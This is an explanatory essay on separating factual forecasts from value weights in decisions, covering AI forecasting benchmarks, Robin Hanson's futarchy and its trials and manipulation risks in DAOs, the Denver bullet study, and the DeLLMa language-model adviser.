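# Separating factual predictions from value tradeoffs in AI judgment

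## Forecasts, values and the decisions that need both

A decision under uncertainty requires judging what each option would bring about and how much those results matter. People arguing over a policy usually mix these judgments, often with little harm. Separating them becomes more attractive when part of the judgment comes from an outside source, such as an expert panel, a betting market or an AI system. The party that decides (the principal) may want to use an adviser's knowledge without adopting its preferences. Several proposals start from this idea, including futarchy, Robin Hanson's plan for people to vote on a measure of welfare and use betting markets to choose policies.

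### A town and its flood barrier

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a flood barrier. A flood would cost the town 100 million. Over the planning period, the chance of a flood is 12% without the barrier and 2% with it. The barrier would cost 6 million to build and would destroy a wetland that the town values at $w$ million.

To compare the options, multiply the cost of a flood by its probability and add whatever the town pays for certain:

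- Without the barrier: 0.12 × 100 = 12 million.
- With the barrier: 0.02 × 100 + 6 + $w$ = 8 + $w$ million.

So the town should build only if $w$ is below 4.

This is a small case of expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Each possible outcome gets a number for how good or bad it is (its utility), weighted by the outcome's probability, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Here utility is negative cost. This simplification treats a 12% risk of losing 100 million as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 12 million, but a town that a flood would bankrupt might well consider the risk worse. Such a town could count the flood as a loss of 150 instead of 100, and would then build for any $w$ below 9.

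A *forecast*, such as the 12% or the 2%, is a stated probability or expected value for something that people can later check. A *value weight* is how much one result counts against another, such as $w$, which weighs the loss of the wetland against money saved. *Resolution* is the event or measurement that settles a forecast so that someone can score it. For the flood, this might be a river gauge reading that shows whether the water passed an agreed mark before an agreed date.

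Two residents could accept every forecast above and still disagree about whether the town should build the barrier. If one values the wetland at 1 million, the barrier costs 9 million in total, against 12 million for doing nothing, so the town should build it. If the other values the wetland at 10 million, the barrier costs 18 million, so the town should not. A hydrologist can't settle this disagreement because it is about how much the wetland is worth.

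A different pair might agree that $w$ is 3 but disagree about the barrier because one of them thinks it would only cut the chance of a flood to 6%. On that forecast, the total for building is 6 + 6 + 3 = 15, so the barrier is not worthwhile. Better modelling could resolve their disagreement. But someone who heard only that one voted for the barrier and the other against it could not tell this dispute from the first.

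In general, if the chance of a flood is $p_0$ without the barrier and $p_1$ with it, the town should build when

$$w < 100(p_0 - p_1) - 6.$$

The forecasts set the threshold, and the value weight $w$ determines which side of it the town falls on. How accurate the forecasts need to be also depends on $w$. In the formula, each percentage point of error in the gap between the two probabilities moves the threshold by 1 million. An error of two points would not change the decision for a town with $w$ at 1, but an error of one point can reverse it for a town with $w$ at 3.5.

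### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of $(o - p)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. An adviser who gave the flood a 12% chance scores 0.0144 if no flood comes and 0.7744 if one does.

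The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. Say the adviser believes 12% but is free to report any number $q$. The score the adviser should expect is

$$0.12(1-q)^2 + 0.88q^2 = 0.1056 + (q - 0.12)^2.$$

Reporting 12% gives an expected penalty of 0.1056. Exaggerating to 30%, perhaps to frighten the council into acting, gives 0.138, and rounding down to zero gives 0.12. Any report that differs from the adviser's real belief raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference.

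Plausible-looking rules can lack this property. If the town scored the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, an adviser who believed the chance of a flood was 12% would have an expected score of 0.2112 for reporting 12% and a better one, 0.12, for reporting zero. Advisers would learn to report zero for every unlikely flood.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events to which they give a 12% chance happen about 12% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone takes fairly little skill. In a region where about one town in eight floods, an adviser could tell every town "12%" and be well calibrated without knowing anything about any river. The adviser's average Brier score would be about 0.106, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but mostly because floods are rare. This is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026)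 compares language models with a reference forecast that uses only the base rate and ignores the content of each question. A single result is even weaker evidence of skill, because good forecasters sometimes give 12% to things that then happen. Measuring skill requires averaging scores over many resolved questions and comparing them with those of forecasters who faced questions of similar difficulty.

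### Why forecasting became a test of judgment

Researchers used forecasting to test human experts well before anyone applied it to machines. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the practice to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and where it would lead. Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see what happened. The experts did barely better than chance. Later work identified a small group of people who did much better, and Tetlock named them superforecasters.

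Harford argues for giving language models the same treatment because, like experts, they are good at producing plausible justifications for themselves. A fluent rationale is weak evidence of good judgment when a system can produce one for almost any conclusion, but a probability stated in advance can be checked against what happens. Forecasting also has a technical advantage over many AI benchmarks, whose answers have leaked into models' training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, points out that this contamination can't happen on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

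No outcome settles $w$ in the same way. Suppose an adviser recommends valuing the wetland at 3 million, the town builds, the wetland is lost, and the river stays low for thirty years. Nothing in those thirty years bears on whether 3 million was the right figure. The town could survey residents about what they would pay to keep the wetland, and an adviser's forecast of the result could be scored, but the score would measure how well the adviser predicts residents' answers. If the average answer is 3, the survey doesn't show that a resident who said 10 was wrong.

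### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

AI systems have quickly improved at forecasting questions whose answers eventually become known. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, combines questions generated from databases with questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

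AI systems reached parity with superforecasters roughly on schedule. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which adjusts for how hard the questions were and runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. A forecaster would earn 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list of events that all went on to happen, so even the best of these scores are far from perfect.

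The Forecasting Research Institute had claimed parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI, whose software breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data offer no good reason to think they differ. The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to account for the gap becomes less reliable over time.

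Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline consists of individuals working largely alone and hardly updating their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The company also asks how much of the AI performance comes from copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw.

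Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that, as of August, someone who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on market questions. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, the latter on just 57 resolved questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple tests. The superforecasters saw prices too, so the option to copy them doesn't obviously favour the AI systems. Access to prices does matter for the town, which probably has no liquid market in its own floods. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above guessing. Those models lack the search tools that the leading systems can use, so the drop for a system like Cassi could be much smaller.

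Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids the stale baseline by having humans and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the forecasts of its ten professional forecasters (Pros) from the bots and compared the two sides on 99 shared questions. The team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the Pros, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier the gap had been 20.03 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the newest figures and reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points, far too little to separate the teams (p = 0.935). Individual humans still have an edge at the top of the rankings, where Pros hold the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in the spring.

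Open competition has produced similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup then under way. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, likened such tournaments to exhibition matches. Together, the two contests suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on ordinary questions of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that these systems "equal or beat" top human performance.

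These figures cover only ordinary questions that have resolved. Metaculus left out any question it had annulled, and its spring questions all concerned events due by May. For now, longer-range forecasts can only be checked for agreement with one another. When Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, one AI system answered 7%, another 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

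The town's forecasts also differ from the benchmark questions because they are conditional (12% if the town doesn't build, 2% if it does). Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, though a proper benchmark was months away.

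Even a system that closed that gap would leave the town with three difficulties. First, if the town builds the barrier, nobody will observe how it would have fared without one, so the 12% can't be scored. The same is true of the forecast for any option the town rejects. Second, value judgments may have entered the forecasts before the town applies its $w$, for instance when somebody decided what damage counts as a flood. Third, forecasting scores don't measure how an adviser weighs outcomes, so an adviser could match the superforecasters on every question that resolves and still value the wetland in a way that hardly anyone in the town would accept.

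## How futarchy votes on goals and bets on policies

In futarchy, voters elect representatives who decide how much weight each value gets, and speculators make the forecasts by betting their own money. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the proposal from a narrower idea of using markets to inform particular decisions.

### From decision markets to a form of government

Hanson first posted the narrower idea on April 25, 1996. *My Best Idea* (2026), a thirtieth-anniversary post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes it as a combination of two older ideas. Economists knew that speculative markets are good at pulling together scattered information, and decision theorists that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a specific choice. The most useful markets should therefore be those that estimate the consequences of each option. Hanson called these *decision markets*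 in a 1999 article, and his October 1999 talk *Decision Markets* presented them as a way to reinvent the policy-advice industry. One of his examples was a market estimating crime rates if gun control passed.

The first version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2000) describes four levels at which markets could replace committees and studies: forecasting a quantity such as a budget surplus, advising on a decision, controlling an agency's decisions, and controlling an entire government. The name "futarchy" comes from government by futures markets. Hanson revised the paper several times, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published it (Hanson 2013).

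Hanson (2007) thinks democracies often fail to get information from the people who have it to the people who decide. A country fails in this way if it adopts a policy that hurts most of its voters, somebody understood the policy, and the voters would have rejected it had they understood it too. As evidence, he notes that only 29% of American adults could name their congressman, that tariff policy tends to follow public opinion over economists' advice, and that governments often consult academics to legitimise what they have already decided. He also attributes an important part of the gap between rich and poor countries to policies that experts knew were bad. His argument relies heavily on this last claim, but the paper doesn't estimate how large that part is.

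Hanson argues in his manifesto *Futarchy* that putting the experts in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A betting market has no fixed membership. People who know little have a reason to stay out, and those who wrongly think they know a lot lose money. In the evidence he cites, betting markets were closer than major polls to US presidential results in 451 of 596 comparisons, and they beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. He concedes that no study had compared markets directly with academic-style institutions.

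None of this evidence concerns goals. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he wants to replace only how it aggregates information. He also suggests that values change more slowly than beliefs about policy and take less expertise to judge, so the elected part of a futarchy could be slower and less expert than today's legislatures. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that values and beliefs aren't so easy to separate.

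### The mechanism, step by step

Applied to the town, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The elected council defines a *welfare measure*, a number that officials will calculate afterwards, and decides who will calculate it.
2. Someone proposes a policy, such as building the barrier, and pays a fee.
3. Two markets open. Both trade an asset whose payout depends on the welfare measure. Trades in the first market count only if the town adopts the policy, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't.
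4. At the end of a short, fixed period, the town compares the prices. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
5. The exchange calls off every trade in the market for the option not taken, and everyone in it gets their money back.
6. Years later, officials publish the welfare measure and the assets in the other market pay out.

Under Hanson's sample rules for a national version, anyone could propose a policy for $100,000 and would get back ten times that if it passed. A price difference might count as "clear" if it were at least twice the usual spread between buying and selling offers in each of two consecutive weeks.

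He also adds a veto based on another market, which estimates the policy's effect on welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. If the current definition has an oversight that makes a harmful policy look good, a trader who notices can bet that the legislature will fix it. A price that indicated harm clearly enough would block the policy.

### A called-off bet with numbers

Suppose the council votes to value the wetland at 3 million. It defines the welfare measure as 110 minus the town's total losses in millions, counting flood damage, the cost of the barrier and the wetland. Each asset pays $1 per point. With the forecasts from before (a 12% chance of a flood without the barrier and 2% with it), the assets are worth:

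| | Payout if no flood | Payout if flood | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier built | $101 | $1 | 0.98 × 101 + 0.02 × 1 = $99 |
| No barrier | $110 | $10 | 0.88 × 110 + 0.12 × 10 = $98 |

Now take a trader who buys one asset in the "build" market at price $x$, and let $q$ be the chance that the town builds. If it builds, the trader has paid $x$ for something worth 99 on average. If it doesn't, the trader gets $x$ back and has neither gained nor lost. The expected profit is

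$$q(99 - x) + (1-q)\cdot 0 = q(99 - x).$$

This is positive when $x$ is below 99 and negative when $x$ is above it, regardless of $q$. Traders who share the forecasts will therefore push the price to about 99, the expected welfare if the town builds the barrier. Without the refund, the asset would be worth $99q + 98(1-q)$, and its price would mix the barrier's effects with guesses about whether the town will build it.

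The "build" price is higher, so the town builds. If the council had valued the wetland at 5 million instead, both payouts in the top row would fall by $2, the "build" price would settle at 97, and the town would not build. The traders' opinions about floods are the same in both cases, and they don't need an opinion about how much the wetland is worth.

Although $q$ drops out of the price, it still affects how much a trader gains by correcting a mistake. A trader who finds the asset at $97 expects to make $1 if the town is 50% likely to build, but only two cents if it is 1% likely. Hanson acknowledges that traders earn little by backing unlikely proposals, but says supporters can try their ideas on a small scale first, or use the same insight to bet on policies that have a better chance.

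A 2026 election shows why a decision-maker might want conditional prices rather than an estimate inferred from other prices. When a scandal hit Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine, the market probability that he would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and the probability of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides the 9-point rise in the chance of a win by the 0.87 rise in the probability of his leaving, and infers that his candidacy was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the news affected the election only by making him more likely to leave. A pair of called-off markets would have priced the party's chances with him and without him separately, and would have done so before the scandal. The Iowa Electronic Markets came close to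 this in 1996, when combined prices implied that Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, was a weaker opponent for Bill Clinton than at least one of his rivals.

Like the town's 99, these are estimates of what happens *if* an option is chosen, and critics dispute whether they also measure the effect of choosing it.

### Setting the welfare measure

Hanson calls the measure for a country GDP+. His simplest version averages the square root of GDP over future years, discounting later years by a few percent annually. The square root makes an extra billion count for less in a rich year than in a poor one. Legislators could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness, give different groups different weights, and include foreigners or animals. They could protect rights by including a large penalty for violations in the measure.

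Hanson expects representatives to build the measure gradually. Anyone proposing a new definition would point to real or hypothetical choices that it gets right and the old one gets wrong, and representatives would decide which errors they could tolerate. The council in the example would have to do this for the wetland, and the markets would not help it choose between 3 and 5.

The council could also get around the markets by changing how the measure is defined. If it wanted the barrier regardless, it could add 50 points to the measure if the town builds it, and traders would then correctly price building above not building. Hanson would let courts strike down definitions rigged this openly, but he admits that much of the deterrence might have to come from public disapproval. At worst, he argues, the system reverts to something like ordinary democracy. He also wants independent agencies to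 calculate the measure, perhaps using the median of several agencies' figures, and would bar the markets from approving policies that substantially change how it is calculated.

### Starting with smaller decisions

Hanson would start with a company rather than a government. When Richard Hanania suggested a bill before Congress as an example in the interview *Futarchy*, Hanson said it would be easier to start with markets on dismissing a chief executive. The 2007 paper describes such markets at an invented company, OldTek. In one market, people trade OldTek shares for cash on the condition that the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter. In the other, they trade on the condition that he stays. If, for 90% of the quarter's last week, buyers in the first market offer more than sellers in the second ask, the board has to dismiss him. Junior employees can trade anonymously, but the chief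 executive must trade under his own name.

A company suits the method because its shares already have a price and most shareholders want that price to rise, so nobody has to design a welfare measure. Hanson also thinks boards usually wait too long to remove a bad chief executive.

He suggests monetary policy next, since specialists disagree less about goals than about how to reach them. The government might score each of the next forty quarters by adding growth and subtracting unemployment and inflation. Each week, traders in three markets would then estimate the total score if the central bank raised interest rates, lowered them or left them alone. In another example, from notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), an aid organisation compares projects by the reduction in deaths that markets forecast for each.

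### When a token's price is the goal

Most of the organisations that have tried futarchy run on blockchains. A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, manages shared funds under rules written partly in software, and its members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own. In *Futarchy in decentralized science*, Weidener and Shilina distinguish two versions of futarchy for DAOs. In one, the markets forecast an indicator that members chose beforehand, such as money raised. In the other, the goal is the price of the DAO's own token.

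Under the token-price version, each proposal opens two markets in the token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. The DAO adopts the proposal if the "pass" price is sufficiently higher. Nobody has to wait years for an official calculation, because the token's current price already reflects traders' expectations about the future. But this version leaves almost no vote on values. A DAO deciding about the town's barrier this way would give the wetland only as much weight as token buyers gave it. For scientific DAOs, whose tokens trade thinly and move with the wider crypto market, Weidener and Shilina preferred chosen indicators to token prices.

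### What the field trials can show

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used token-price futarchy the most. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counts at least a dozen teams using MetaDAO's system. The startup Sanctum's first market on the system drew over 200 trades in three hours, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs 'one great success' to become Solana's go-to governance model*.

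MetaDAO's markets rejected a proposal for the organisation to sell two venture capital firms $3 million of tokens each at 30–40% below the market price, The Defiant reported in *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. The team had about $1.8 million in cash and wanted money to hire. So the markets can stop a deal that the organisation's own team favours, which matters if the alternative is a board that usually agrees with management. It is harder to tell whether stopping the deal was wise, because nobody will see what the token would have been worth with the extra $6 million.

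A proposal that passes in the markets may still not be carried out, as a 2026 case showed. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take Private* describes a buyout of a project's token holders, worth an estimated $450,000 to $585,000. An earlier version passed in the markets in June, but nobody carried it out, and a buyout went through only on the third attempt. Traders in a "pass" market therefore have to price what will happen after a proposal passes, including the chance that nobody acts on it. MetaDAO has also needed people to run it. *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024) reports that the organisation moved away from full decentralisation because too few proposals were getting through for it to act efficiently.

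Optimism, another blockchain network, ran a trial in 2025 that did compare markets with its usual Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP tokens. The goal was to increase *total value locked*, the value of the assets people deposit in a project, over 84 days. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money.

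The markets and the council agreed on two projects. Deposits in the markets' selections grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The markets picked the two best performers and also the worst. This is very weak evidence that the markets choose better, because the two selections differed by only three projects each and one project decided the result.

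The forecasts were far too high. Those for the five winners added up to about $239 million, and one participant in the council's vote put the actual gain at about $31 million. Only the order of the projects determined who got a grant, so exaggerating every forecast equally wouldn't have changed the winners. But the order was wrong too. The markets' first choice, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and gained nothing, apparently because people confused deposits in the project with deposits of the token it issues. The council made a similar mistake and ranked it second. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated forecasts, because forecasters had nothing to lose, and that some people traded to influence the grants.

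The same participant argued that the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names, and proposed comparing against random selection instead. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. The contest also ranked projects by how much they would grow with a grant, even though a project might grow just as much without one. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats the effect of the grants as a separate question. Optimism's partner Uniswap planned a follow-up without play money.

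Other trials described as futarchy don't test the full method. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* calls its markets a futarchy experiment, but traders were betting on which projects a funding round would rank in its top or bottom tenth. Accurate prices would show that traders can predict the funders' choices, but not whether those choices are good. Weidener and Shilina compared past decisions by VitaDAO, which funds longevity research, with what futarchy would have chosen, and found that the two always agreed. But they ran no markets, and instead estimated the results of passing or failing each proposal themselves, already knowing what had happened.

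*AI Safety Research Futarchy* is closer to Hanson's design. It describes markets for choosing projects in MARS, a research mentorship programme. Because research has no share price, each project is judged on the average of several yes-or-no outcomes. A plain average weights each outcome equally, which is a value judgment the organisers had to make before trading began.

### Thin markets and long waits

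A *thin* market has few traders, so a single trade can move its price a lot. Hanson argues that a market with power over an important policy can't stay thin. If it were cheap to move the price, people who wanted the barrier would do so, people who didn't would move it back, and speculators would join in to profit from whichever side overpaid. He notes that laboratory markets have aggregated information well with just four traders, and in the 2000 version he suggests subsidising a market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell. If no market forms, the existing policy continues.

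This is plausible for the number of traders, but even a busy market can be too imprecise. In the town's case, one point separates two assets whose payouts range from $1 to $110, and ordinary noise could easily reverse their order. Requiring a larger gap would prevent accidental approvals, but it would also reject worthwhile policies. If the "build" price had to be 2% higher than the other, it would need to reach $99.96, and the town would turn down a barrier worth building. For small effects, Hanson suggests bundling decisions, for instance by having markets approve a general rule for all such projects, or using a narrower measure on which each decision has a visible effect.

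Long waits also discourage traders. If the planning period is thirty years, few people will tie up their money that long to correct a one-point error. Hanson proposes paying out in an investment such as index fund shares, so that money in the market keeps earning a return. He would also shorten the wait by defining total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as officials will define it next year. But traders would then have to predict future councils' value weights as well as floods. Optimism settled on 84 days partly because of delays in its schedule, and the town would learn almost nothing about a flood barrier in that time.

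### Manipulation

If prices determine policy, a contractor who wants to build the barrier could try to get it approved by buying the asset to raise its price. Hanson replies that a manipulator is like any other trader with no useful information. Traders who suspect this will sell at the inflated price and profit at the manipulator's expense, and the prospect of such profits attracts better-informed people. He argues that manipulators add only noise on average and may even make prices more accurate. He cites laboratory experiments and a field experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, in which the effect of large racetrack bets disappeared within about twenty minutes.

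A much larger field experiment found more lasting effects. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on the platform Manifold. They placed bets in randomly chosen markets, raising some prices by five percentage points and lowering others, and left the rest as controls. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move, as were those with a matching market on another platform. A follow-up using currency redeemable for dollars gave similar results.

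The researchers suspect that the changes lasted because five points was small enough for traders to mistake for a response to new information. This is a problem for decision markets, where a small change can reverse a choice. Traders betting on what would happen if one town built one barrier are also unlikely to have a similar market elsewhere to check. But nobody was relying on these Manifold prices to decide anything, so the experiment doesn't test Hanson's claim that a market's influence on decisions would itself attract opposing traders.

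A manipulator can also target the number that settles the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) documents this in very short contracts on an asset's price, where traders who hold a contract trade the asset itself just before settlement to move its price in their favor. Hanson considered it unlikely that anyone could corrupt national welfare statistics to sway a decision, but a token's price is much easier to manipulate.

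A 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, described the broadest attack on the token-price version. In one example, a proposer asks a DAO to pay their company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes, and the rules require the "pass" price to be 2% above the "fail" price. To win, the proposer has to buy every "pass" token that anyone will sell for $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents each time. If holders sell 10 million, this costs $400,000 and the proposer comes out $600,000 ahead. The attack is unprofitable only if holders sell at least 25 million. If it fails, the exchange cancels and refunds the "pass" trades, which is what makes the price conditional, so the proposer loses only the submission fee.

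Hanson's speculators should respond by selling, but a holder who sells a "pass" token gives up their stake in the DAO if the proposal passes, so many would rather accept a 2% loss. Letting outsiders bet against the token would bring in more sellers, though those sellers risk losing heavily if the proposer knows something good about the proposal.

In another of the post's examples, a company threatens to withdraw its services unless the DAO overpays for them. The threat lowers the "fail" price, so the proposal to overpay passes even though every price is accurate.

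The post concludes that someone has to screen proposals before trading begins, and that DAOs would then have to trust the reviewers, who could approve their own bad proposals and block others. One commenter replies that the problem is mostly theoretical. He or she would mark a token down by 5–10% if a proposal extracting 1–2% passed, because more extraction would probably follow. With a 7% markdown, the proposer in the first example would overpay by 9 cents per token, or $900,000 on 10 million tokens. The proposer would still profit, but a markdown that large would probably attract many more sellers. The original poster answers that each proposal faces the same 2% test, so approving one doesn't make the next easier to pass.

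The post uses constructed examples, so it shows that these attacks are possible but not how often they would work. MetaDAO's rejection of the discounted sale is some evidence that traders resist bad terms, although a $6 million deal is much more conspicuous than the mildly harmful proposals that worry the post's author. The post's conclusion applies less to Hanson's plan for governments because that plan has always included gatekeepers. Its courts rule on which proposals are valid, and its constitution can put some policies out of the markets' reach. DAOs that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting anyone would have to trust gatekeepers and so give up part of what attracted them to it.

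## Expert panels and AI advisers that supply only the facts

Futarchy pays traders to forecast, but a principal can also separate factual questions from value questions by putting them to different people. Two researchers did this in the 1970s to settle a dispute over police ammunition, and several recent designs for AI advisers are similar.

### The Denver bullet study

In 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought too often failed to stop someone from firing back. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the dispute that followed. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it would flatten on impact and so stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that it was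 an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet that caused worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them.

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published their study in 1976, thought the argument was stuck because people were defending or attacking whole bullets. Someone who favoured the hollow-point might believe that it caused fewer injuries, or might simply care more about protecting officers. Politicians had ended up acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and ballistics experts as poor policy makers. So Hammond and Adelman split the question:

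1. Policy makers said what mattered in a bullet. This gave three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each dimension.
3. Hammond and Adelman gave the dimensions equal weight and combined them with the ratings.

The bullet they recommended had more stopping effectiveness than the standard one and was less likely to injure people seriously or endanger bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

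The ratings below are invented to show how the weights matter. Higher numbers are better in every column, so a bullet that rarely harms bystanders gets a high rating for bystander safety.

| | Stopping | Low injury | Bystander safety | Total, equal weights | Total, 60% on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 40 | 50 | 50 | 46.7 | 44 |
| Bullet A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bullet B | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 66 |

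Bullet A scores better than the old bullet in every column, so it is the better choice under any weights. But the choice between A and B depends on the weights, so no ballistics test can settle it.

The effect of equal weights depends on how people list the dimensions, so equal weights aren't neutral. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. Equal weights therefore put about two-thirds of the total on what was nearly a single property. If the council in the invented case had merged the two safety columns and given the merged column half the weight, A and B would have tied at 60.

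Several things made Denver a favourable case. Laboratories can test every candidate bullet before the police buy any, so experts can check claims even about the rejected bullets. The town can't test its barrier this way. The two sides in Denver also seem to have cared about the same few effects, though they preferred different bullets. Finally, the recommended bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so nobody who cared about those effects had a reason to keep the old one. If every option had made something worse, the council would have had to defend the weight it gave each effect.

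Hammond's earlier research inferred people's weights from a series of judgments instead of asking for them. In a 1954 study by one of his students, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A weighted sum of test features, fitted to each clinician's estimates for half the patients, predicted the same clinician's estimates for the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. The clinicians' estimates had a median correlation of only 0.47 with the patients' measured IQs, or 0.64 when clinicians also saw what the patients had said. So researchers can recover how someone weighs evidence even when the person weighs it badly. They could check the clinicians' estimates against measured IQs, but they have nothing equivalent for checking a council's weights for injury and stopping power, so the method can only describe those weights.

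The division also needs experts who can settle the facts. One proposal from the same period was a science court, where scientists would argue a disputed factual claim before judges. *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, a book chapter adapted from a 1979 article, notes that it is inherently difficult to show that something has no effect, for example to disprove the claim that five gallons of apple juice per person per year is harmful. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judges still have to decide who bears the burden of proof, and that decision depends partly on values.

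### Language models that forecast and weigh in separate steps

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an early language-model adviser around expected utility. A user describes a goal, the options and some background. For example, a farmer who wants to maximise revenue might ask which fruit to plant. The system then takes four steps:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the goal, with a few possible values for each.
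2. It rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts the ratings into probabilities, treating the factors as independent.
3. The software samples possible futures and pairs each one with an option. The model ranks small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the goal, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
4. Ordinary code averages each option's utility over the sampled futures and picks the highest.

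The user can inspect every step but supplies only the goal. Both the forecasts and the utilities come from the model.

Liu and colleagues scored the final choice in 120 farming problems with up to seven fruits, counting it as correct if that fruit later had the highest price times yield. DeLLMa's best version was right 73.3% of the time, against 33.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview when asked directly. In a similar test with shares, the figures were 64.2% and 35%. These models are all old now, so the gap is weak evidence about what current models need.

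The forecasts mattered little to these results. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with equal probabilities for every value, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 60% to 58.3%. This is probably because the ranking step, which was meant for utilities, also involves forecasting. To rank "apples, weak demand" against "pears, strong demand" for a farmer who wants revenue, a model has to estimate the revenue from each.

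The experiments hardly tested values, because every user wanted money. Liu and colleagues also ranked pairs of results themselves, and agreed with the models 65–70% of the time and with each other 77.5% of the time. This measures how well a model applies a stated goal, but a council would also want to know whether the system gave the wetland the same weight as residents do. DeLLMa also has trouble with long tasks. *PlanU* (2025) found that it did well on two-step block-stacking problems but got much worse as the number of steps grew.

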